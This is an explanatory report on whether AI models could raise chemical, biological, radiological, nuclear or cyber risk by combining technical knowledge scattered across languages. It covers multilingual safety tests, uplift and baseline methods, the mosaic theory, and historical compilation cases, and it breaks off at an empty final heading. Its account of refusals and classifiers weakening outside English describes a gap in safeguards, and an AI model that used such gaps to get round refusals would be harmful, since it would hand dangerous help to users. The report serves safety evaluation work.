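# Cross-lingual aggregation and hazardous capability uplift from AI models

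## What is cross-lingual aggregation, and why might it matter for dangerous capabilities?

Cross-lingual aggregation means collecting pieces of information in different languages and combining them into something usable. Historians and patent lawyers have long done this by hand, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read and translate far more text than any person. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raised this as a safety problem. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) argues that some of the relevant technical knowledge is in communities and publications that use other languages, so English-only tests may give too low an estimate of what a model can find. A developer that tests a model only in English could therefore release it after underestimating its dangerous capabilities.

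Suppose someone owns a 1960s camera with a stuck shutter. The maker's service sheet exists only in Japanese, a German collectors' newsletter explains which grease hardens with age, and a Portuguese repairer once posted the measurements of a replacement spring. An owner who reads only English may never learn of these sources. A model that found all three, translated them and put the steps in order would have performed cross-lingual aggregation. The safety question is whether a model could do the same with knowledge that helps people build weapons or attack computer networks.

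### The Forum and its brief

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page describes the Forum as an industry-supported non-profit, founded in 2023, that is funded by fees from its member firms and does no lobbying. Representatives of those firms sit on its board. The Forum's *Membership* page lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies know their own testing better than outsiders do, but they also have a stake in how governments judge it.

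The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists the eight-page document as an issue brief, not a technical report. It contains no experiment. It collects emerging industry practice on testing models in many languages, including a tiered scheme for deciding which languages get full coverage. The claim about non-English knowledge appears in one sentence of the introduction, which uses the word "may" and cites no study. The footnotes support other statements, such as the statement that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 spoken languages. The claim is therefore best read as a hypothesis from people in a position to know, which still needs evidence.

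### Basic terms

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The term covers accidents and protective work as well as weapons. For example, a fire brigade's CBRN unit trains to wash people down after a factory leak.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Suppose twenty hobbyists each get a weekend, a search engine and a translation tool to fix a broken camera, and eight succeed. Another twenty get the same things plus a model, and eleven succeed. The uplift is three more repairs per twenty people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in the same way, as the increase in a non-expert's ability that comes from model assistance, relative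 to public tools alone. Uplift can be zero or negative. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "human uplift study" a misnomer because some such studies find no improvement.

The baseline is what people can do without the model, given stated tools, time and expertise. For the camera it is eight repairs in twenty, and that figure holds only for those tools, that weekend and that level of skill. If the hobbyists had a month, the baseline would rise even though the model stayed the same. Paskov and colleagues call the comparison group inside one study its control condition, and keep "baseline" for the reference point that lets readers compare results across studies or over time. The Forum's broader usage covers whatever resources, expertise, time and tooling a user would have without the model.

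Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing sources and tools already allow. If two in twenty hobbyists ruin a camera without the model and three in twenty ruin it with the model, the total risk with the model is three in twenty, but the marginal risk is one in twenty. *Apertus* (2025) reports that testers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, applied this reasoning to weapons and found no answer comprehensive and specific enough to be more useful than other sources a person could reach quickly. Such a judgment depends on which languages the person can read, because a page in an unfamiliar language is quick to reach only for someone who knows to look for it and can get it translated.

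Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, compares marginal risk to a ladder in the institute's 2026 guide, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, such as money, training or a laboratory. A model can add others, and Musheno counts translation among them. The risk depends on the distance that remains. A team that already reads five languages gains little from translation, while a person who reads one gains more but may still lack materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

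A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model giving dangerous help. For example, the developer of a homework tutor that should explain algebra without giving the answers could train the model to decline requests for them, or leave answer books out of the training data. The developer could also add a classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers as allowed or not allowed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a test with Farsi prompts in which one small classifier flagged every prompt in the fraud category and 96.5% of those in the sensitive information category. When results get worse outside English, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, it remains unclear whether the model, the classifier or both are at fault, and each would need a different repair.

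High-resource languages, such as English, have a lot of digital text available for training models, and low-resource languages have little. Yoruba counts as low-resource even though it has tens of millions of speakers, because the label depends on the amount of text. Researchers have to estimate which group a language belongs to. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) groups languages by how much text they have in mC4, a large public collection of web pages, because the amount of each language in the tested models' own training data is unknown.

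### Refusing less and knowing more

When someone switches from English to another language, a model may refuse less often. It may also have or find more information, because the other language gives it access to material that isn't available in English. Discussions of multilingual risk often treat these effects as one, though the evidence for them comes from different kinds of test.

Refusal tests put the same request to a model in different languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) put 315 requests from an existing safety benchmark, each in ten languages, to 61 model configurations (models under particular settings) and collected 1.9 million responses. Earlier work had led them to expect the weakest refusals in low-resource languages. They found this for some model families, but 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in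 English. Because the request is the same in every language, such a test cannot show whether a model can provide more information in one language than in another.

Testing this requires questions about knowledge specific to particular regions. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, largely from school, university, professional and licensing exams, and paired each one with an English translation. Some questions are about topics that few English sources cover, such as traditional instruments or local historical figures. On region-specific questions, four commercial models scored between 4.3 and 9.7 percentage points higher in the original language than in English. Refusal is very unlikely to explain this gap, because developers don't train models to withhold facts about topics like traditional instruments.

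The result has limits. Some of the gap may come from poor translation, because a model produced the English translations and humans did not fully check them. Eighteen of the twenty open-weight models (models that anyone can download) did better in English. Each question also requires only one fact, so a high score shows that a model can access local knowledge, but not that it can combine that knowledge with other information.

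A single test can also mistake inability for safety. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small open model on a standard set of forbidden requests in English and five other languages. When asked for song lyrics, the model reproduced them in English but not in Yoruba, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Counting violations would make the model look safer in Yoruba, when it was only less able. This apparent safety disappears as models improve, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* warns that safety results outside English may change drastically as models become more capable in those languages.

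The cleanest remedy is to measure capability and safeguards separately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (December 2024) distinguishes maximal capability evaluations, which measure the most a model can do before safeguards are added, from safeguard evaluations, which measure what still gets through afterwards. The developers of Apertus have since done something similar across languages. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that they repeat their manual checks in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian before each release, and that for malicious uses, including CBRN, they also test versions of the model with the trained refusals removed. A poor answer from such a version suggests that the model lacks the ability, since refusal can no longer explain it.

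The Forum's July 2026 claim is about capability, but most of the failure patterns the Forum lists concern weak safeguards. Better refusals in more languages would help with weak safeguards. They would do less about the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that are harmless alone become sensitive in combination, because a model has no obvious reason to refuse a harmless piece in any language.

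### Five links in a chain

For cross-lingual aggregation to make AI models more dangerous, five things have to hold together.

1. **Useful knowledge exists only outside English.** If the Japanese service sheet has a good English edition, the other languages add convenience and little else.
2. **Joining the pieces adds something.** The sheet, the advice on grease and the spring measurements have to produce a repair that no one of them would produce alone.
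3. **Models do join them.** A model might answer questions about the service sheet in Japanese and still fail to use it when an English speaker asks for help with the shutter.
4. **Current safeguards miss it.** For a weapon in place of a camera, trained refusals, classifiers and filtered data would all have to let the combined help through.
5. **The result beats search and machine translation.** A patient owner with a search engine and a free translation tool might find the same three documents.

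Strong evidence for one link does not establish the others. If each of the five links independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be about one-third. The links are probably not independent, since a model good at finding obscure material may also be good at combining it, but the calculation shows how quickly a plausible story becomes less likely as it requires more conditions.

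The Forum's own claim depends on only part of the chain. English-only tests could understate what a model can retrieve if useful knowledge lies mainly in other languages and the model can find it there, even one document at a time. The remaining links must also hold for the world to be more dangerous, and not just for the tests to be incomplete.

The comparison with search and machine translation is the hardest to define, because machine translation is itself a form of AI. Some uplift studies restrict the people without a model to basic internet search, while others give them different software or human experts. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that any control group has some technology available, including things people used to call AI and no longer do. If researchers leave translation tools out of the baseline, they credit the model with work that free software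 already does.

No public study found so far tests the whole chain, but existing work covers parts of it. Romanou and colleagues measured access to local knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues measured refusals. Gupta and colleagues address the concern about aggregation most directly. They write that a model may reduce the skill a non-expert needs to turn dispersed information into a coherent plan, and they compared plans from 527 participants who worked with a model, with internet search, or first with one and then with the other. The study did not vary language, so its results cannot show how much of any gain came from material in other languages.

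Developers may have run fuller tests in private. The Frontier Model Forum notes that keeping CBRN and advanced cyber evaluations private is increasingly standard. Of the 16 uplift studies Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees, three were unlikely ever to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. The gap in the public record is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small and no evidence that it is large.

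Some of this secrecy is justified, because test items can contain sensitive operational details that could leak through any translator, translation service or annotation platform that handles them. This report omits hazardous specifics for the same reason. Its examples come from cameras, exams and song lyrics, and they don't name any hazardous agent, procedure or source document, or any language in which someone might look for one.

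## When does combining public facts create something new?

The term "mosaic effect" comes from arguments about government secrecy. For example, in a small office, one colleague might order a cake, another might book the meeting room for Friday evening, and a third might ask which wine the boss likes. Nobody hides these facts, but a person who learns all three can guess that the boss is about to get a surprise party.

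David Pozen, then a Yale law student, wrote the first detailed study of the mosaic theory for the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"* reproduces his abstract, which calls the theory a basic precept of intelligence gathering. The theory holds that items of little or no use to the person who has them can become significant when combined with other items, because the combination shows how they relate. Pozen studied how agencies use it under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets people request government records. An agency that relies on the theory withholds a document that is harmless on its own because someone might combine it with other information to work out a secret.

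The idea can also be used against the government. Just Security, a website on national security law, reports that Justices Alito and Sotomayor of the US Supreme Court supported a version of it for surveillance, in which the length of the monitoring and the amount of information gathered both matter. Watching someone's car for a month instead of a day may reveal an illness or a love affair rather than just an errand.

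Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, helps with all of these disputes by distinguishing the theory as a statement about the world from its use by governments. It is uncontroversial that insignificant facts can become significant together. The theory becomes controversial when a government uses it to justify withholding records, silencing people or collecting private information. The same distinction applies to AI models. It is easy to accept that combinations can be dangerous in principle, but harder to tell whether a particular combination adds anything.

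### The US rule on compilations

The US government has a written test for when combining facts creates something new. Section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship". That relationship must meet the ordinary standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

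The order was still in use in April 2026, when an FBI official cited it in a court declaration as the source of their authority over classified records (Napier, 2026). The rule is older than the order. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, quotes the same words from the previous order.

The most important requirement is that the items must not already reveal the relationship. The cake, the room and the wine meet it because none of them mentions a party. Three newspaper cuttings that each announce the party would not. More data makes a hidden relationship more likely, but someone still has to find one, so size alone should not be enough. However, the Federation of American Scientists also reports that the Navy issued guidance telling officials to consider classification by compilation because of the large volume of data it holds.

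The ordinary standards narrow the rule further. The government must own, produce or control the information, and an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. The order therefore doesn't cover a summary that a private person assembles from published papers, with or without an AI model.

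Some specialists doubt that the rule makes sense even for government files. A guide to classification on the Federation of American Scientists website objects that if the government leaves each item unprotected, an adversary can collect the items and make the same compilation, though the guide acknowledges many exceptions. Another paper on the site proposes classifying the revealing items themselves from the start instead.

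That remedy suits an agency that controls its own documents, but it offers little help with scientific papers, patents and manuals already published in many countries. For those, the outcome depends on how much work and skill it takes to find the right items and combine them. An American weapons laboratory once tried to measure this.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because officials worried about which unknown country, the "Nth", would be next to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified records, describes what survives of the documents.

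The laboratory planned for one year. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for another job at the laboratory in 1966. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report that December, after about three person-years of work, and submitted the design to a hypothetical test in April 1967.

To keep hints out, the managers isolated the team from the rest of the laboratory, where many people knew the answers. The supervising committee communicated with the team only in writing, because a facial expression could have revealed that the physicists were on the right track. The team could use the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical support. All three held security clearances, because under US law any weapon design they produced would be secret as soon as they created it, even though all their sources were public.

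The laboratory judged the design credible. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told the physicists the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

In AI evaluation terms, the experiment measured a baseline of what three able physicists could do with a good library, 1960s computers and about three years. It shows that people can turn open sources into something a government considers highly secret, but not that the sources contributed more than the physicists' own ability. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested that they could not. The laboratory hired selectively, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also did original design work, well beyond collecting and sorting documents.

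They had one advantage over the wartime scientists who built the first bombs, who could not be sure that a bomb was possible. Knowing that a problem has a solution is itself information, and by then this information was public.

The result was also a design on paper, and a cost appendix assumed that turning it into weapons would take factories and several hundred staff. Frank said at the briefings that most technical people thought knowledge and understanding were much harder to transfer than blueprints. This point about tacit knowledge also matters for AI models.

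The experiment had only one team and no comparison group. The report mentions possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, so the physicists may not have been fully cut off from secret information. Government reviewers have withheld the whole bibliography, so outsiders cannot tell how many pieces of information the physicists combined, how hard each was to find, or whether any were in a foreign language.

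### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 an American court had to decide whether combining public facts could make a secret. That March, the US government asked it to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that the author, Howard Morland, had used only information that any diligent person could find. The government replied that even public information could be censored once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it, if the result threatened immediate and irreparable harm.

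In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) sided with the government and temporarily barred publication. Only part of his reasoning concerns combining public facts. The other part was his finding that the article contained some important concepts that were not public at all. To that extent, the case was an ordinary dispute about disclosing secrets.

Warren also found that the article gave a fuller and more accurate account than any earlier publication, although scattered sources had already disclosed some of the material. Public sources had suggested several possible designs without settling which was right. Morland had needed enough expertise to separate relevant information from irrelevant, and to ask the right questions or guess well. On this view, much of the value of a compilation comes from what its author leaves out, because five relevant documents are more useful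 to a reader on their own than in a pile of five thousand.

Warren worried that the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by avoiding "blind alleys". He thought it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb also requires advanced industry and a group of skilled scientists. He gave an example from the late 1930s, when French physicists left an elementary idea out of an equation and nobody in the field noticed for about a year. The example shows how one missing piece can delay experts who have all the others. The article's likely uplift was therefore to save time for states that already had most of what they needed.

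The dispute ended without a higher court ruling on the argument about combination. According to Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, other people disclosed the secret while the case was under way, and newspapers printed what they wrote. The government then gave up the case, an appeals court lifted the order, and the magazine published the article in November 1979.

The ending gives limited support to the magazine's claim that a diligent person could find the information, because the lawsuit had already made it public that there was something to find, and some of the people who came forward were physicists. Their success is weak evidence of what an untrained person could have assembled the year before. It does show that a combination is hard to suppress once several people can make it independently.

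### Operation Mosaic

An FBI test sounds closer to what an AI model might do, because it involved recombining existing documents instead of designing anything. William Webster, then the FBI's director, described it in a 1982 article. Staff reviewed files that the bureau had released under the Freedom of Information Act after removing what it thought was sensitive. They found that "seemingly innocuous information" could be combined with records released at other times, or with what a requester already knew, to give clues to the identity of an FBI source or the extent of an investigation.

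Almost everything known about Operation Mosaic comes from a few remarks by Webster. In *Operation Mosaic*, Gradecki (2016) requested the FBI's records of the test and noted that the bureau had never published details or results. The FBI answered that it had no matching documents.

Ryan Shapiro, a historian of national security, received similar answers and sued. His complaint in *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (Shapiro, 2016) dates the operation to the mid-to-late 1970s and alleges that the FBI ran it partly to win support for weakening the information law. That is one side's allegation, but the FBI did have an interest in the result.

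The courts could not establish what records exist. The Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018) summarises a first ruling, which accepted the FBI's searches as adequate. The D.C. Circuit reversed part of that ruling in December 2019. Its opinion, *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, describes an FBI spreadsheet that had listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive to one of Shapiro's searches. The FBI later said the files were either irrelevant or destroyed, but the court found this explanation insufficient and sent the case back.

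Operation Mosaic is therefore weak evidence. Nobody outside the FBI knows how many documents the staff used, how long they took or how many of their inferences were wrong. It also matters who combined the documents, because people who already know an informant's name will see clues to it in many places, while an outsider with the same pages might suspect a dozen innocent people. A useful test would count false leads as well as true ones.

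### Why mosaic claims are hard to check

Pozen accepts that the mosaic theory is "essentially valid" but objects to how agencies apply it. In *Sum of Its Parts*, a 2005 WNYC Studios radio interview, he said the government usually argues that unknown adversaries might use a document in some unknown way, which nobody can really rebut. Almost any fact might also matter when combined with another, so an agency with a weak case for secrecy can always invoke the theory.

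Pozen described a case in which the government closed deportation hearings to the press and public. The government argued that small details from the hearings could add up to a threat to national security, and it applied this argument to a whole class of hearings without examining what any one of them would reveal. The court accepted the argument, partly because it thought it could not see the mosaic that the details might form. Pozen found this odd, since the judges were supposed to check whether such a mosaic existed.

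One argument for deferring to security agencies is that they know more than judges about which pieces of information matter. An agency may also be unable to prove that the pieces fit together without disclosing what they reveal. Pozen agreed that courts should defer to expertise, but said they should still reject claims of unrealistic threats. His example was a reporter's request for statistics on how often the FBI used a certain kind of search warrant. The government claimed that adversaries could learn from the pattern, but the court examined the claim for itself and ordered the release. As of 2005, this was the only information-law case the government had lost after using the mosaic argument. That record is weaker evidence of the argument's influence than it seems because, as Pozen pointed out, the government wins most national security cases anyway.

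Claims about AI have similar problems. A researcher who says that a model's harmless answers could add up to a dangerous capability may be right, and may have good reasons for not showing how. But if the claim doesn't specify who would combine the answers, with what tools and in how much time, no result could count against it. The claim that a model is harmless because the information it provides is public needs the same details, because it also assumes something about who can find and combine that information.

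An experiment could test whether combining public facts creates something new. Researchers could give one group of people the separate pieces, mixed in with a large amount of irrelevant material, and give another group the finished compilation, then compare how well each group does on a harmless task. If the groups did equally well, the combination would have added little for people of that skill level. The Nth Country Experiment had only the first group, and Operation Mosaic, as far as anyone can tell, had neither.

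### What language models change

Until recently, few people had both the skill and the time to combine documents, which meant reading them, remembering them and noticing a connection. Klein (2024) argues in *AI and Declassification* that language models weaken this limit. Klein, who once chaired the US government's privacy and civil liberties board, was writing about foreign intelligence services that study redacted American documents.

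Klein's argument starts from the fact that language models infer likely text from context. A model may pick up patterns in how officials write that human readers miss. It can also work through far more documents than a small team of analysts, who would have to choose what to read. Many of its guesses may be wrong, but Klein thinks the effort would still be worthwhile, because an expert can discard the bad guesses and follow up the good ones.

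This last step matters for dangerous capabilities. An intelligence analyst can check a guess against years of experience and other sources. A beginner who asks a model to combine technical facts may have neither, and one confident error among six correct statements can ruin the result. Klein's reasoning therefore applies best to people with expertise, and less well to beginners unless the model makes few errors or can find and correct its own.

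Klein also points out that a published document remains available to every later model. An official who judged a release safe in 2024 could only test it against the people and tools of 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. Likewise, an editor who published a harmless-looking technical paper in 1985 had no reason to consider a tool that could compare it with thousands of others in languages the editor had never studied.

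Klein calls a dramatic cut in government transparency "deeply misguided" because public trust in intelligence agencies depends on openness. He notes that AI can also speed up openness, and says the State Department had used it to review more than 450,000 diplomatic cables for release. One of his proposals is that agencies run their own models on a document before releasing it, to see what the models can infer.

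Such a test would partly answer Pozen, because an agency could show a judge that a model had recovered the secret, or admit that it had not. Klein warns that the test would give only limited assurance, since an adversary may have a better model or more documents. He reports no such experiment, and no public study found so far runs one on real information-law releases. Models may plausibly have changed the scale of mosaic-making, but the size of the change remains unmeasured.

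### Six pieces and a practical skill

Even a modest improvement in finding individual facts could greatly increase the chance of finding all the facts a task requires. Suppose that repairing an old camera requires six facts, and that an amateur has an independent 50% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If a model raises the chance for each fact to 90%, the chance of finding all six rises to about 53%. That is a 34-fold increase, even though the chance of finding each fact has less than doubled.

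Language could matter to the mosaic effect. Suppose the amateur has a 90% chance of finding each of five facts, but only a 10% chance of finding the sixth because it is in a language they can't read. The chance of finding all six is about 6%. A model that raises the chance of finding the sixth to 90% increases the chance of finding all six to about 53%, although it has helped with only one fact. Free translation software might do much the same.

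Now suppose the repair also requires a practical skill that only 2% of amateurs have, such as seating a tiny spring without bending it. No more than 2% of amateurs can then succeed, however good the information becomes.

| Chance of finding each fact | Chance of finding all six | Chance of finding all six and having the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 53% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 2% |

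In the last column, the model still makes success 34 times as likely, but success is also still rare. Among 1,000 amateurs, the expected number of successes rises from about 0.3 to about 11. That difference wouldn't matter for a broken camera, but it would matter for a capability that could kill many people, even though both percentages are small.

The same distinction affects how to read uplift studies. Gupta and colleagues compared written plans, so their results apply mainly to the first six requirements. Plans could improve a lot while completed work improved very little if few participants had the practical skill.

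The calculation depends heavily on the chances being independent, and they rarely are. A person who is good at finding one obscure document is usually good at finding the next, and one document often cites another. Suppose that half of the amateurs are good searchers who find each fact 90% of the time, while the other half find each fact only 10% of the time. The average chance per fact is still 50%, but about 27% of the whole group finds all six without a model. A model that brings everyone up to 90% then doubles the success rate instead of multiplying it by 34. Multiplying average probabilities together can therefore make the baseline look far too low and the model's contribution far too large.

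The 2% ceiling holds whether or not the requirements are independent, but the uplift below it also depends on whether the amateurs who can find the facts are the ones with the practical skill. If the 1.6% who would find all six facts anyway are all among the skilled 2%, a model can add less than half a percentage point. If none of the skilled amateurs would find all six facts on their own, nobody succeeds without the model, and up to 2% could succeed with it. The two cases have the same rates of search success and practical skill, so only a study that measures both abilities in the same people could tell them apart.

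The ceiling depends on what the 2% means. If it is the share of people who have the skill, trying again doesn't help the others. If everyone has a 2% chance of getting the spring in on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, an amateur with enough springs for fifty attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that taught the skill, or suggested a repair that avoided it, would raise the ceiling too.

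## How much technical knowledge exists only outside English?

Cross-lingual aggregation helps someone only if the English sources lack something they need. Few studies directly measure what English sources lack. Most count documents by language, and their estimates of the English share range from less than two-thirds to almost all.

### Counting documents

The lowest estimate comes from conservation research. *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science* (Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland, 2016) searched Google Scholar in 16 languages for documents from 2014 with the keywords "biodiversity" and "conservation". Of the 75,513 documents found, 35.6% were not in English. About nine-tenths of those were in Spanish, Portuguese, simplified Chinese or French.

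*A smack of all neighbouring languages* (Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière, 2025) counted almost 88 million articles and conference papers from 1990 to 2023, across every field of research. The English share fell from 93.9% to 85.5% over that period. The study also followed 1.48 billion citations to see which languages researchers cite.

Estimates depend heavily on the choice of database. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, with Web of Science, an older commercial one. *A two-sided academic landscape* (2016) covers only the most cited documents in Google Scholar.

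| Study | What it counted | Share in English |
|---|---|---|
| Amano and colleagues | Google Scholar results on biodiversity conservation, 2014 | 64.4% |
| Céspedes and colleagues | OpenAlex articles, 2000–2020, after hand-checking a sample | 68% |
| Céspedes and colleagues | The same articles, by OpenAlex's own language labels | 75% |
| Pradier and colleagues | Articles and conference papers, 2023 | 85.5% |
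| *A two-sided academic landscape* | Most cited documents in Google Scholar, 1950–2013 | 92.5% |
| Céspedes and colleagues | Web of Science articles, 2000–2020 | 96.4% |
| Pradier and colleagues | Works cited by other papers, 1990–2023 | 98.9% |

### Why the figures differ

Web of Science selects journals partly by how often researchers cite them, which favours English. OpenAlex accepts almost anything with suitable catalogue data. In *Growth of non‐English‐language literature on biodiversity conservation*, Chowdhury, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) found 97,014 non-English conservation articles in Google Scholar, 10,226 in Web of Science and 4,483 in Scopus, another commercial database. Part of the gap arises because they used translated keywords in Google Scholar and English keywords in the other two.

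Google Scholar's larger set of results was also less reliable. On average, only 66% of its results were about conservation, and only 26% of those had been peer-reviewed. Both figures were 91% for Scopus. Applying these averages leaves roughly 17,000 relevant, peer-reviewed articles in Google Scholar and 3,700 in Scopus, which reduces the difference between them from 22-fold to less than fivefold.

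OpenAlex overstates the share of articles written in English because it labels many articles in other languages as English. It infers an article's language by running software on the abstract, or on the title if there is no abstract, and many articles in other languages have an English abstract. Céspedes and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that 14.7% of all the labels were wrong and that about 5.5 million Chinese articles were labeled as English.

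Pradier and colleagues also used OpenAlex's labels but found a higher English share, probably because they included only papers with a DOI, a permanent code that publishers pay for. They cite a survey in which 54% of Latin American journals in a directory of open-access journals had no permanent identifier of any kind, so they regard their figures for other languages as minimums. The apparent decline of English is also uncertain. *In the spotlight*, from Digital Science, the company behind the database Pradier and colleagues used, says the growth in other languages may partly reflect wider collection.

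The share of research published in English varies by field. Pradier and colleagues found that almost all papers in natural science and engineering were in English, and even in the social sciences and humanities the share was 91%. Conservation is therefore a poor guide to how much engineering research is published in other languages. But the study's count includes only articles and conference papers published since 1990, so it leaves out manuals, theses, technical reports and everything older, such as the Japanese service sheet for a 1960s camera.

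The citation figure is the hardest to interpret because it may mean either that papers in other languages contain little of value or that most researchers cannot read them. Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues offer some evidence for the second explanation in *The role of non-English-language science in informing national biodiversity assessments*. They examined one biodiversity report from each of 37 countries and territories where English is not an official language. On average, 65% of the references were in languages other than English, compared with 3.4% in the assessments of the main international body on biodiversity.

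Three-quarters of the report authors who answered a survey said they cited non-English academic work because it was relevant. Convenience may have played a part, since about a quarter had trouble understanding English sources. Still, people who know a country's wildlife well find uses for literature that the rest of the world rarely cites.

### From documents to knowledge

The knowledge in a Portuguese document may also be available to English readers. Its author may have published the same result in English, or someone else may have found it independently. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes write a thesis in their first language and then an article in English, but did not check for such duplicates.

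Two fields with the same share of non-English documents can differ widely in how much of their knowledge is missing from English. Suppose that 35.6% of a field's documents are not in English. If one in twenty of those contains something that no English source covers, about 2% of all the documents hold knowledge missing from English. If half of them do, the figure is about 18%.

Some non-English documents are partly available in English because they have an English title or abstract. Amano and colleagues checked samples from their 2016 search and found that 48% of the Spanish documents and 35% of the Japanese ones had neither. An English keyword search would be unlikely to find these. The others had an English title, an English abstract or both, but an abstract usually gives the result and leaves out most of the method, so someone trying to repeat the work would still need the full text.

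An English title also doesn't guarantee that people can find a paper. Tatsuya Amano, the lead author, searched Google Scholar for six of his own Japanese papers, all of which had English titles. He found only two by their English titles, but all six by their Japanese ones. Better translation would not have helped a reader who didn't know the papers existed.

### What English-only reviews miss

Reviews of research evidence offer a better test, because reviewers try to find all the relevant studies. In *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021) recruited 38 native speakers of 16 languages, who screened 419,679 papers in 326 journals for tests of conservation measures, such as nest boxes for birds. They found 1,234 such studies, and an existing database held 4,412 in English that met the same criteria.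 A reviewer who read only English would have missed about 22% of the combined total.

The team also checked what the extra studies covered, which comes closer to measuring knowledge. On a world map divided into two-degree squares, English studies covered 952 squares and studies in other languages added 238, an increase of 25%. The number of bird species with evidence rose by 32%, mammals by 9% and amphibians by 5%. One Japanese study reported on relocating Blakiston's fish owl, an endangered species.

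These gains should be discounted somewhat, because in 10 of the 16 languages the studies tended to use weaker designs than English-language studies. A study of another species may also contain no new idea. If English-language studies already show that nest boxes help forty kinds of bird, a Hungarian study of one more is valuable to people protecting that bird, but it contains no new technique. On the other hand, the search probably missed some studies, because it left out theses and reports and the team did not have time to screen all the journals it had identified.

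In medicine, leaving out non-English publications seems to matter less. Hausner, Sturtz and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports*, re-examined 70 reports by a German agency that assesses medical treatments and tests. Only 126 of the 2,328 publications in those reports were not in English, and removing them changed the conclusions of four reports. In a wider review they cite, using only English-language evidence changed the statistical significance of 23 of 259 pooled analyses (9%).

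Research on children's health shows a similar pattern. *Grey literature in systematic reviews* covers 129 reviews, 128 of which had searched for non-English studies. Only 34 of the 780 studies that the reviews included were in a language other than English.

In the four German exceptions, removing studies in languages other than English changed 13 individual findings and left 12 of them with no usable data. One report concerned a motion device for injured knees that is hardly sold outside Germany. The agency considered all ten of the decisive studies highly biased, so their loss may not have mattered much in practice. But the pattern suggests that a foreign-language source matters most when it is the only source, which is also when an average is least informative about it. The camera repair example given earlier is similar, because the five easy facts were useless without the sixth.

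A likely reason for the difference between the two fields is that conservation depends on local facts. Knees work in much the same way everywhere, so an English trial can answer a German doctor's question, but a study of British owls is less useful for understanding owls in Japan. Most of physics and engineering is more like medicine than conservation, because their principles hold in every country. Practical details may remain local, such as how a particular factory maintained a particular machine.

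### Why reviewers stay in English

Many reviewers leave out studies in languages other than English. *Language Inclusion in Ecological Systematic Reviews and Maps* (Hannah, Haddaway and colleagues) examined 72 reviews in a leading environmental journal. Of these, 44% neither searched for nor considered studies in other languages, and another 18% accepted such studies but searched only in English. Among reviewers who gave a reason, the most common was a lack of time or resources, followed by a lack of language skills.

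Many reviewers still leave out research in other languages, even though machine translation is available. *Language inclusion intentions in scoping reviews* (Wang and Moody, 2025) examined 249 plans for broad reviews of a subject, all published in 2024. Just under half included any language besides English, and only a quarter of those mentioned machine translation. In 2021, Amano and colleagues advised caution in using machine translation because even a few critical errors could have serious consequences for a review.

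AI models could therefore help professional researchers as well as beginners. If experts ignore a body of literature because it is slow to read, a tool that reads it quickly may show them something new. An AI trial that limits its control group to English sources may give a wrong estimate of that benefit. Faster reading does not add useful material to the literature, though, and the native speakers in the 2021 conservation study kept about one in every 350 papers they screened.

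### The Ufimtsev case

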